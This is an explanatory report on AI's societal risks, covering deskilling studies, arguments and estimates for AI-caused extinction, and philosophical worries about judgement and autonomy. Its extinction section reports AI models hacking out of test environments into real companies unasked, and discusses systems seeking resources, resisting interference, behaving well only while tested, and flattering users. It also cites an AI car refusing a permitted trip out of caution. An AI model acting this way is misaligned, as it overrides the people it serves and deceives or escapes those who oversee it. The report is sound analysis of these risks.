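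Something other than lost skill may have caused the fall in detection. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and total colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the study has no data on how long they looked. Detection fell most at the centres that had started highest, which Budzyń and colleagues admit could be regression to the mean. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that detection of advanced adenomas did not significantly decline, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of 27 years' experience to lose their ability to spot polyps. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less focused and motivated when the software was off. That would still be bad for patients, but it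 might be easier to correct than lost skill.

A longer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no deskilling. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without detection software, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they had the software, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then to 36.3% without it. Their final rate was not significantly different from their starting rate after adjustment for differences between patients.

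This trial also has weaknesses. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, and three of the less experienced ones did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. But the trial ran for more than three years and compared doctors' performance after the software was permanently removed with their own earlier performance. The Polish doctors still had the software on other days and may have come to wait for its prompts. On balance, the claim that AI has made experienced doctors worse at their jobs rests on one doubtful study. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, likewise found direct evidence of clinicians losing skill only in the Polish data.

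### Do learners fail to acquire them?

The evidence that AI can stop people learning is stronger, because researchers have randomised who gets access to it. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2025. After a mathematics lesson, pupils practised with their notes and textbook alone, with those and a chatbot based on GPT-4, or with those and a version of the chatbot that gave hints but not answers. They then sat an exam without help. Compared with notes and textbook alone, the plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, from about 32% of the marks to 27%. The hints-only version raised practice scores by 127% and made no detectable difference to exam scores.

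The plain chatbot gave correct answers only about half the time, but Bastani and colleagues found that the main problem was pupils using it as a crutch, not its errors. Their most common message was "What is the answer?", and they did not realise that they had learned less. Pupils took the exam straight after the practice, so the trial shows a failure to learn on the day but not how long the gap lasted.

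Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found something similar among adults. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a code library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. This half did not finish significantly faster, and on a quiz afterwards without AI they scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the marks. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test the skill people need to catch a model's errors. Programmers who left the coding or debugging to the assistant averaged below 40%, while those who also tried to understand the code averaged at least 65%. However, these groups had two to seven people each, and stronger programmers may have chosen the better methods. In a pilot study, 35% of the participants told not to use AI used it anyway.

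*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) is harder to classify. In its first trial, adults worked through 12 fraction problems with or without GPT-5 and then did three more alone. Those who had had access to GPT-5 solved 57% of the last three, against 74% for the others. The screening had probably kept more weak participants in the AI group. A second trial fixed this, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. Across all the trials, which involved 1,222 people, AI help lasted only 10 to 15 minutes. People don't forget fractions that quickly, so the AI group had more likely missed some practice or stopped trying, especially as their pay did not depend on their answers.

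Other trials find that AI helps students learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 American undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test taken without it, and were still 5.1 points ahead a week later. The gains lasted for students who used AI for explanations but faded for those who had it write for them. The tests had only five multiple-choice questions, so they measured a narrow kind of learning.

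The Turkish and American results may differ because of what the AI replaced. The Turkish exam tested the same kind of problem the chatbot had been solving for the pupils. The American students spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information, and their test covered the topic, so AI mostly relieved them of work the test did not measure. Consistent with this, Fan's review concludes that results tend to depend on whether the student or the AI does the thinking, but it notes that no trial has randomised this directly.

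Self-discipline seems to matter as well. *Does Generative Artificial Intelligence Improve Students’ Higher-Order Thinking?*, a meta-analysis of 29 studies, finds a benefit on average, but it is about three times as large for students who manage their own learning well as for those who do not. Pupils may also make little use of a tutor that doesn't do the work for them. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, in which pupils were assigned to practise on Khan Academy, a learning website, with an AI coach. They gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations in mathematics, about what the website achieves without AI. The median pupil messaged the coach in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

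### Calculators, maps and the skills nobody misses

One objection is that people have always dropped skills that machines made unnecessary. Few adults can do long division quickly or navigate by the stars, and few mind. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) quotes a surgeon, Nabil Chehade, who used to worry that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. He says that fifteen or twenty years later they don't need to, because the newer techniques can deal with many of the complications.

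Research on calculators mostly supports the objection. Hembree and Dessart (1986) combined 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators in lessons generally did no worse with pencil and paper, and often did better. The exception was fourth grade, where sustained use seemed to hold average pupils back. Calculators were therefore harmless once children had learned some arithmetic. Navigation is a less reassuring precedent. The US Naval Academy brought back lessons in celestial navigation in 2015 because an enemy might disable GPS.

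AI also differs from a calculator in how much it can take over. When calculators took over arithmetic, schools could spend more time on reasoning. Fan cites an analysis of 574,740 student conversations with Anthropic's Claude, in which students most often delegated creating and analysing. If students delegate those, it is not obvious what schools should move on to.

Still, the objection is right that losing a skill is not always a harm, though it is when people need the skill because a machine has failed. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked the speed sensors. The plane could still fly, but the crew, who had little training in flying by hand at high altitude, stalled it, and all 228 people on board died. Casner, Geven, Recker and colleagues (2014) later tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found their hand-flying rusty but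 mostly sound. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks that automation usually did for them, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display. How much this matters depends on how quickly someone must take over, and an accountant whose software crashes can wait until the next day to call a colleague.

People may also need the skill to oversee a machine that is working. Suppose an AI system is wrong in 2% of cases and an expert catches 80% of its errors, so that 0.4% get through. If the expert's skills decline and they catch only 40%, 1.2% get through. But if the system also improves and errs in only 0.5% of cases, 0.3% get through, and clients are better off than before despite the expert's decline. As AI improves, ordinary mistakes become a weaker reason to preserve human expertise. The case for preserving it remains strong where a single missed error could be catastrophic,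 or where the concern is that the system is pursuing the wrong goal.

Finally, a skill may be valuable in itself. *Brainrot* (2026) lists losing the meaning that people find in mastering something as one downside of relying on AI. Machines can surpass people at a skill without causing that loss. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, and millions of people still play. But chess players practise because they enjoy it, while most people who learn to read X-rays or draft contracts do so because someone pays them to. If employers stop paying for these skills, some people will lose a skill that they took pride in but would not have kept up as a hobby.

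### Extent and recovery

Nobody knows how much skill people have lost to AI so far. Fan concludes that the evidence doesn't show whether whole populations have lost skills, because the trials are small and the large datasets rarely measure what people can do alone. One exception is a learning platform with 3.2 million recorded interactions. After ChatGPT appeared, students there spent less time on problems that AI could solve, and their scores fell on supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones. This looks like a failure to learn, although the data are observational. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey in which 70% of American nurses and 77% of physicians feared losing skills by relying too much on AI.

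Little is known about how long the effects last either, since most of the trials tested people within hours. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) warns that such results do not by themselves establish lasting skill loss. One trial of 120 students in Fan's review included a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied without one.

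None of these studies retrained people to see whether they recovered. Older research suggests that skills lost through disuse may be recoverable. Hermann Ebbinghaus showed in 1885 that relearning forgotten material takes less time than learning it the first time. Resuscitation skills, which fade within months of a course, improve again with short refreshers. *AI as Teammate* calls restoring the lost practice the most straightforward remedy in principle.

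Failing to learn a skill may be harder to remedy than losing one. 凤凰网's *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays the view of Simar Bajaj, a medical student, and Joseph Sakran, a trauma surgeon, that doctors who forget how to reason may recover the ability, while those who never learned it may not. They offer no data, and adults can learn new skills, but a 40-year-old doctor has patients to see and may not get a second residency. Bajaj and Sakran recommend that trainees regularly work through cases without AI, much as American regulators advise pilots to fly by hand occasionally.

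A whole occupation can lose a skill when its last practitioners retire. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, no longer knew how to make a material codenamed Fogbank. The agency had kept few records, and almost everyone who knew how to make Fogbank in the 1980s had retired or left. Relearning how to make it took the agency years and tens of millions of dollars.

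## The destruction of humanity

Researchers can count lost jobs and test what pupils have learned, but nobody can run a trial of human extinction. The case that AI could kill everyone is therefore an argument about systems that mostly do not exist yet. It has four premises:

1. People will build AI systems far more capable than themselves.
2. Some of these systems will have goals that conflict with human survival.
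3. Those systems will be able to act on their goals.
4. Nobody will stop them in time.

The probability of extinction by this route is the product of the four premises' probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier premises are true. Someone who thinks each premise is 80% likely gets 0.8⁴, or about 41%, while someone who thinks each is 30% likely gets about 0.8%. Their conclusions differ about fiftyfold, although neither holds an extreme view of any single premise. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worked through six similar premises and estimated a 5% chance that humans would permanently lose power by 2070, with or without deaths. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

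### Building systems more capable than people

The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in September 2026 that "we have no idea how to create such machines." He thinks that enlarging language models won't be nearly enough. He dismisses the hope that models will invent the missing techniques themselves as an idea futurists have promoted since the 1960s.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, tries to support the same objection with data, but neither of his two arguments works. The first is that progress has followed a smooth curve, with no sign of machines speeding up their own improvement. He calculated that curve from the growth of computing power, not from measured performance, and his formula assumes steady returns, so the curve could not have shown an acceleration. The second is that returns are diminishing, because yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge,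 fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose nearly fivefold. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains had to shrink as the best models approached that limit.

El Louadi also calls current models narrow, a description that, like Amigud's, is out of date. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports leaps in AI's ability to speed up AI research. People still direct that research and pay for the computers, so nobody has yet seen machines improve themselves unaided over many generations. But the premise requires only that capabilities keep rising, by whatever means. Newport is right that nobody has a design for superintelligence, but companies had no design for proving hard theorems either and built models that can do it largely by training at greater scale.

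Forecasts of when AI might surpass human abilities are unstable. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous year's survey. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116, though the two events are almost the same.

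### Goals that conflict with human survival

Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding behaviour they like rather than by writing goals line by line, so a system may learn an unintended goal that earns the same rewards. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, stress that the danger does not depend on consciousness or hatred. More resources, continued operation and freedom from interference could help with many tasks, so a system might seek them whatever its final goal. For example, a system that tried to do as much computation as possible might cover people's farmland with power stations without being hostile to them. Sienicki and Sienicki add that this does not mean every capable system would seek power.

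Sceptics reply that nobody has found a lethal goal in a real system. El Louadi points out that chatbots tend to flatter their users, which looks more like excessive deference than rebellion. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) reports that executives at AI companies say more powerful models usually follow users' intentions better, although the consequences can be worse when they don't.

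Events in 2026 weakened this reply. Samuel Marks, who leads an AI oversight team at Anthropic, wrote in September that models from several developers had hacked their way out of secure tests and into real companies, "even though no one asked them to do this". The tests measured hacking ability, so the models seem to have pursued an assigned goal by forbidden means rather than formed any plan against people. Still, this is a small-scale example of the failure the argument predicts. Whether such failures could become lethal depends on whether training methods improve as fast as the models do. Marks says researchers so far have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

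### What extinction would require

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, argued that AI depends on people too much to kill them. People mine the metals, run the power stations and build the chip factories, so a superintelligence would presumably protect humanity, much as people have reason to protect the plants that make their oxygen. Richards and colleagues also doubted that robots would catch up with software. These arguments have held up better than their description of AI as easily fooled and prone to failures of logic. In late 2026 people still have to build the data centres, and an AI system that killed everyone would soon lose its power supply. But companies have strong commercial reasons to build robots that would end AI's dependence on people, and people would then lose the protection it gives them.

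In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examines whether AI could kill everyone if it tried, not whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. The team then examined nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change.

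Nuclear war would probably not kill everyone. Even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland. Disease is more dangerous. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but AI would still have to kill the people in communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would leave some habitable land, if only near the poles. However, a few hundred million tons of much stronger greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic people make in a year, could leave no habitable land at all. The hypothesis therefore failed, although Vermeer thinks each of these scenarios would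 be immensely hard to carry out.

Killing everyone is much harder than killing nearly everyone. With 8.2 billion people alive, even a pathogen that killed 99.9999% of them would leave about 8,000. The survivors would also be the hardest people to reach, because they would be on remote islands, in submarines or already in hiding. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that an argument that AI would cause extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and survival would all fail, and evidence that AI could cause a terrible disaster doesn't explain this.

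Vermeer's team concluded that AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to recruit human helpers and hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating without people, since it would have to pursue the survivors after society collapsed. The first requirement seems to contradict the usual argument, in which people die as a side effect of some other goal, but both may be right about different stages. A system that had just escaped from a laboratory could hardly wipe out humanity by accident, but one that had already managed the harder task of gaining control of the world's industry might, if it kept building until the planet was too hot to live on.

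The RAND study covers only threats that people already understand. A system that far exceeds human abilities might find others, and nobody knows how to estimate the chance of that. Much of the disagreement about the third premise is about how much weight to give this possibility.

### Stopping it in time

Richards and colleagues expect people to have many chances to intervene. An economy that could run without humans would need automated mines, ports and chip factories, and people would see them being built. Governments could also refuse to give AI control of weapons, or act after a smaller disaster. Some forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) thought such warnings would lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union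 would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

The test escapes of 2026 were a warning of this kind, and the response was mixed. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated. Yet Nolan reports that on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. Marks says companies keep building because they face commercial pressure and fear less responsible competitors. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said he favours both voluntary slowing and binding rules.

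Warnings also have to be recognisable. A system that could tell when it was being tested might behave well until nobody could switch it off, and profitable automation may not look like a warning. People could approve every step and later find that they could not go back, perhaps surviving but without any influence. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2025) recommends paying less attention to the worst conceivable outcome and more to how institutions embed AI. That is sensible even for someone who fears extinction, because whether people can still disconnect AI depends largely on what they have built it into.

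### Deliberate misuse

People could also use AI to try to kill everyone. The system would be doing what its user wants, so this would not require superintelligence or a goal that its developers failed to notice.

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that some safety assessments are too reassuring because they assume that making biological weapons takes hands-on knowledge that an amateur could not get from a model. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The case shows that a determined person can teach himself difficult laboratory work, but building a bomb is very different from making a contagious virus, let alone the combination of pathogens that RAND's team had in mind.

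A small number of people want everyone dead. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had apocalyptic beliefs, trained scientists and plenty of money. Its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people, but its attempts to spread anthrax killed nobody. AI might have supplied some of the competence it lacked. To cause extinction, however, human attackers would have to keep hunting survivors after society had collapsed, while being as vulnerable as anyone else to any disease they had released. Misuse of AI therefore seems much more likely to cause a catastrophe than extinction, unless the attackers use a system that can kill the survivors without their help.

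### The statements of September 2026

On 7 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on social media and accused the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune (2026) counts this as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from leading AI companies since 2023. Unlike in earlier cases, colleagues who were staying agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their developers intend. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

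Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that hardly anyone questioned where these claims came from. In his view, the AI industry has set the terms of the debate and promoted a myth of geniuses whose creations nobody else can understand. Ball is right about expertise, because people don't learn how many would survive a pandemic by training language models, and an estimate like Hubinger's depends partly on such matters.

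The claim that the industry imposed the story is weaker. Ball mentions earlier warnings by Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom was selling AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI and left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable". Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he resigned two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising its value. Suspicion of marketing applies more naturally to Hubinger and Marks, who still work for a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public. This evidence makes marketing a poor explanation of why so many people, inside and outside the companies, hold similar views, though it doesn't show that Hubinger's figure is accurate.

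### Estimates of the probability

The best-known estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are several years old. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked researchers about extinction, using three versions of the question assigned at random. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, subject experts debated with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. AI Impacts, the group behind the researcher survey, ran it again in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, now polls a standing panel. In May and June 2026 it asked the panel about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years, a lower threshold than extinction.

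| Source and sample | Outcome | Horizon | Estimate (medians, except Hubinger's) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI advances cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | None | 5% |
| Grace and colleagues, 661 AI researchers, 2023 | The same outcome, caused by inability to control AI | None | 10% |
| Grace and colleagues, 655 AI researchers, 2023 | AI advances cause the same outcome | 100 years | 5% |
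| Persuasion Tournament, 88 superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Persuasion Tournament, AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel, 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Over 10% |

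Forecasters think AI is much more likely to kill many people than to kill everyone. In the tournament, AI experts gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of people by 2100, four times the chance they gave for extinction. Superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance, nearly six times their own estimate for extinction. Experts consider smaller disasters much more likely still, and in 2026 the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

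### Why the estimates differ so much

No one can calculate these probabilities from past frequencies, because humanity has never gone extinct or encountered an AI system more capable than itself. Humanity has survived for some 300,000 years, which limits how high the risk from asteroids and volcanoes can be, but not the risk from a new technology. People may therefore rely on each other's estimates, and language models may do the same. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the first of the 2023 questions. The middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. But 18% of the models' explanations referred to experts, surveys or forecasts, so their agreement probably reflects published estimates more than independent evidence.

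People also mean different things by "doom". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and Grey and Segerie list his estimates alongside others' figures for extinction. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told The Spectator that his best guess is that a baby born now is more likely to be killed by AI than to finish high school. That implies a chance of about 50% or more within about eighteen years, but AI could kill an individual without causing human extinction. The 2023 survey's 5% figure covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so it includes futures in which AI kills nobody.

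The choice of respondents matters at least as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, their median answer to a slightly altered version of the first 2023 question was between 40% and 60%, roughly ten times the researchers' figure. People who are worried about AI are more likely to attend such events, and to take jobs in AI safety. Selection can also lower estimates. Superforecasters earned the title on questions that resolved within a year or so, which rewards expecting little change. That habit may mislead them on a question about an unprecedented technology over most of a century.

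Small changes in a question's wording can produce inconsistent estimates. Extinction through failure to control AI cannot be more probable than extinction from AI in general, because it is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Yet in 2023 the median estimate was 10% among researchers asked about loss of control and 5% among those asked about AI in general. The tournament's organisers found a far larger effect among American college graduates. The median estimate for extinction by AI was 2% when respondents were asked for a percentage, but about 1 in 30 million when they were shown examples of very unlikely events and asked for odds. Most people seem to have no settled number, only a feeling that the risk is small or worrying, which they fit to whatever scale they are given.

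The estimates also depend on how fast forecasters expect AI to improve. In the 2026 panel, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. By December 2026, AI could already do more than the slow scenario allows but was still well short of the rapid one in physical work, so neither figure applies directly.

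## The argument that the deeper threat is to judgement and meaning

Some philosophers think that people who argue about the probability of extinction are worrying about the wrong danger. Martin Heidegger made this case in Germany in the 1950s, when the main fear was the hydrogen bomb. Several writers now make a similar case about AI, though most rely less on his theory than on the claim that AI will erode particular human abilities.

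### Heidegger and the bomb

On 30 October 1955 Heidegger gave a speech in Messkirch, his home town, for the 175th anniversary of a local composer's birth. He told the audience that humanity faced a "far greater danger" than destruction in a third world war, and that this danger would arise if people managed to prevent the war. Technology might then dazzle them so thoroughly that "only calculative thinking will continue to matter", as Trauma and Philosophy's *Our Greatest Danger* (2021) translates the line.

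Heidegger used "calculative thinking" to mean planning, research and organisation, in which people take a goal as given and look for a better way to reach it. In meditative thinking, they ask what the goal means and why it matters. He thought people needed both, but that meditation was what made them human, so a society that gave it up could survive the atomic age and still lose its humanity.

Heidegger had set out the theory behind this in a 1953 lecture, *The Question Concerning Technology*. He argued that modern technology is at bottom a way of seeing, which he called enframing, rather than a collection of machines. Seen this way, everything is "standing-reserve", or stock, which the philosophy publisher Urbanomic explains as whatever people can measure, calculate and exploit. An airliner on a runway is just transport capacity waiting for orders. A forester who walks the same paths as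 his grandfather is now a supplier to the paper industry, whether he knows it or not. People become stock too, and Heidegger pointed out that managers already talked about "human resources". He concluded that lethal machines were not the main threat, because "the actual threat has already affected man in his essence".

Heidegger ranks this danger above war because he thinks enframing drives out every other way things could matter to us, and so damages whatever gives other goods their value. He is not claiming that it is more likely than war or that it will kill more people.

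A theory like this makes it hard to tell one harm from another. Heidegger, who had joined the Nazi party in 1933, said in an earlier version of the lecture, given in 1949, that mechanised farming was in essence the same as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers. He later cut the comparison, but it followed from the theory. If a combine harvester and a death camp have the same essence, then essence is a poor guide to which dangers are worse. The theory can also imply that preventing a disaster leaves us in deeper trouble. Trauma and Philosophy argues that bombs left in their hangars lull people into thinking all is well, and that manageable problems such as climate change hide the real danger.

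### The versions about AI

Some philosophers apply Heidegger to AI directly, as Thomson does in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI* (2025). *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) argues that no AI system can escape enframing, however large it grows. In Heidegger's account, people care about their choices because they know they will die and their time is short, so a machine that does not face death would have nothing at stake.

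Nir Eisikovits, the philosopher who wrote the Scientific American essay on automated judgement, makes a more down-to-earth argument, which adds two losses to the loss of judgement. People value coming across a place, a person or an activity by accident, and recommendation engines replace these chance discoveries with predictions. And if ChatGPT puts an end to written assignments, teachers lose one of their main ways of teaching critical thinking. Eisikovits calls fears of catastrophe "overblown and misdirected" and says that they obscure these subtler losses. He contrasts AI with Covid-19, which killed almost 7 million people, and says AI was nowhere near able to do that kind of damage. He therefore ranks the threats by probability, and doesn't claim that a diminished humanity would be worse than extinction.

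In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) argues that calling a system "superhuman" because it solves problems faster than people implies that being human is mostly a matter of solving problems. In September 2023 she asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who warns that people may lose control of superhuman AI, how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could be more than human. She agrees with Bengio that unreliable AI in weapons and infrastructure is dangerous, but she objects that calling AI superhuman teaches people to undervalue their own agency. People presumably give up more readily what they have learned to undervalue, so for Vallor this threat is fundamental because of what it causes.

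Nautilus quotes an example of the talk she dislikes, Geoffrey Hinton's remark in 2023 that humanity may be "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". It is harder to say whether such talk changes how people see themselves. Calculators have been superhuman at arithmetic for decades without making people feel less human, but mathematicians who have watched a machine prove the theorem they were working on may feel differently.

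Krook, who makes the boldest claim, assumes an AI system that is far more intelligent than people and sincerely acts in their interests. People would then have to choose between following its decisions and making worse ones of their own, until deciding for themselves looked irrational. In his example, a self-driving car refuses to take you to your best friend's birthday party because the roads are wet. He compares this future to a conservatorship, in which a court hands someone's decisions to a guardian, but with the whole human race as the ward. The biggest threat, he writes, is "that humans will become more like machines". He holds that no reward can make up for the loss of autonomy, so he considers this harm worse than the others.

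The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, set up a Council on AI Ethics in February 2026. Its founding document, *Offloading Ourselves* (The New Atlantis, 2026), calls concerns about job loss, bias and safety vital but says they do not reach the deepest questions, which are about meaning and purpose. The council wants to ask "Who are we, and who do we hope to become?" before asking what to do about AI. But the question to ask first need not concern the greatest harm. People have also disagreed about the purpose of human life since at least Socrates, and AI policy can't wait until they agree.

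### One argument in four steps

Put together, these writers suggest the following argument:

1. Certain capacities and activities make a human life worth living.
2. Reliance on AI erodes them.
3. The loss would be general and hard to reverse.
4. The loss is therefore more fundamental than the loss of jobs, and even than a danger to survival.

Krook comes closest to defending the whole argument. Eisikovits accepts the claim about erosion but expects humanity to survive in an impoverished form, and the council asks questions more than it predicts a loss.

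### Which capacities, and who chooses them?

Writers who make this argument name different human capacities as under threat. Heidegger's main concern is meditative thinking, which he thought grew best in people rooted in a native soil. Eisikovits names judgement, chance encounters and critical thinking. Vallor stresses conscious self-reflection and empathy, and Krook names autonomy, a person's capacity to determine the course of their own life. People can easily mistake the habits of their youth for human nature. In the Messkirch speech, Heidegger complained that radio and television kept people chained "hourly and daily" and made them strangers to their own villages, but many people now remember evenings around the television as a shared life that phones destroyed.

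A worse problem is that if independent judgement is what makes a life worth living, then the lives of people with severe intellectual disabilities or advanced dementia are not worth living. I doubt any of these writers would accept that. They could say instead that losing judgement harms people who have it or could have had it. In *Creating Capabilities* (2011), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum distinguishes fasting from starving, because someone who fasts could eat. Similarly, a monk who vows obedience lets his abbot run his life but can still leave the monastery. On this view, people who let AI choose their dinner or even their career are harmed only when they can no longer choose for themselves.

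Krook wants more than this, because he thinks that nothing can compensate for lost autonomy. His main argument is about the "happy slave". Slaveholders in the American South claimed that slaves were content, and Krook answers by citing Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Douglass's testimony shows that the slaveholders were wrong about the facts, but not that freedom would outweigh happiness if the happiness were real. Slaveholders also beat people, sold them and lived off their work, none of which Krook's benevolent AI would do.

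His other example is the singer Britney Spears, whose father controlled her money, her work and her daily schedule under a conservatorship from 2008 to 2021. She told the court that she wanted her life back. Krook takes this to show that having someone else make your decisions is disempowering, even when they act in your interest. But Spears also alleged that she was not allowed to have a contraceptive device removed, so her case may be weaker evidence about guardians who treat people well.

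Many people are happy to hand decisions to an adviser they trust. For *Not All Patients Want to Participate in Decision Making* (2005), Levinson, Kao, Kuby and colleagues asked more than 2,700 American adults about medical care. About half preferred to leave the final decision to their doctor, but 96% wanted to be offered choices and asked their opinion. It seems that most people will trade some autonomy for a better outcome but object to being ignored. This supports a weaker premise than Krook's, but one that still gives some reason to object to a car that won't take you to a party.

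### Does relying on AI erode them?

The trials of pupils and programmers suggest that people learn less when a machine does their thinking, but the evidence that experts lose established skills is weak. These studies tested skill at algebra, coding and detecting polyps, but not whether people become worse at deciding how to live, which is what most of these philosophers care about.

Krook cites a survey in which Microsoft researchers asked 319 office workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. The more confidence workers had in the AI, the less critical thinking they said they did. Krook concludes that their skills are wasting away, but the survey asked about effort, and people can put less effort into a task without losing the ability to do it. The worry about chance encounters has slightly better support. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*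 (2020), Anderson, Maystre, Anderson and colleagues found that recommended listening on the music service was less varied than listening people chose for themselves, and that people whose taste broadened over time tended to rely less on recommendations. But the study measured variety rather than chance encounters, and many people have come across a favourite band because an algorithm suggested it.

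People who use AI heavily often describe gaining agency rather than losing it. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore. Participants kept video diaries, and researchers then interviewed them for about two hours in their homes and offices. Participants most often reported a stronger sense of agency, which the paper defines as the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world around them. A woman in Singapore credited AI with her higher pay. A New Yorker with several jobs and few people to turn to called her chatbot her "advisor" and "big sister". She said it had helped her reverse her prediabetes, leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired.

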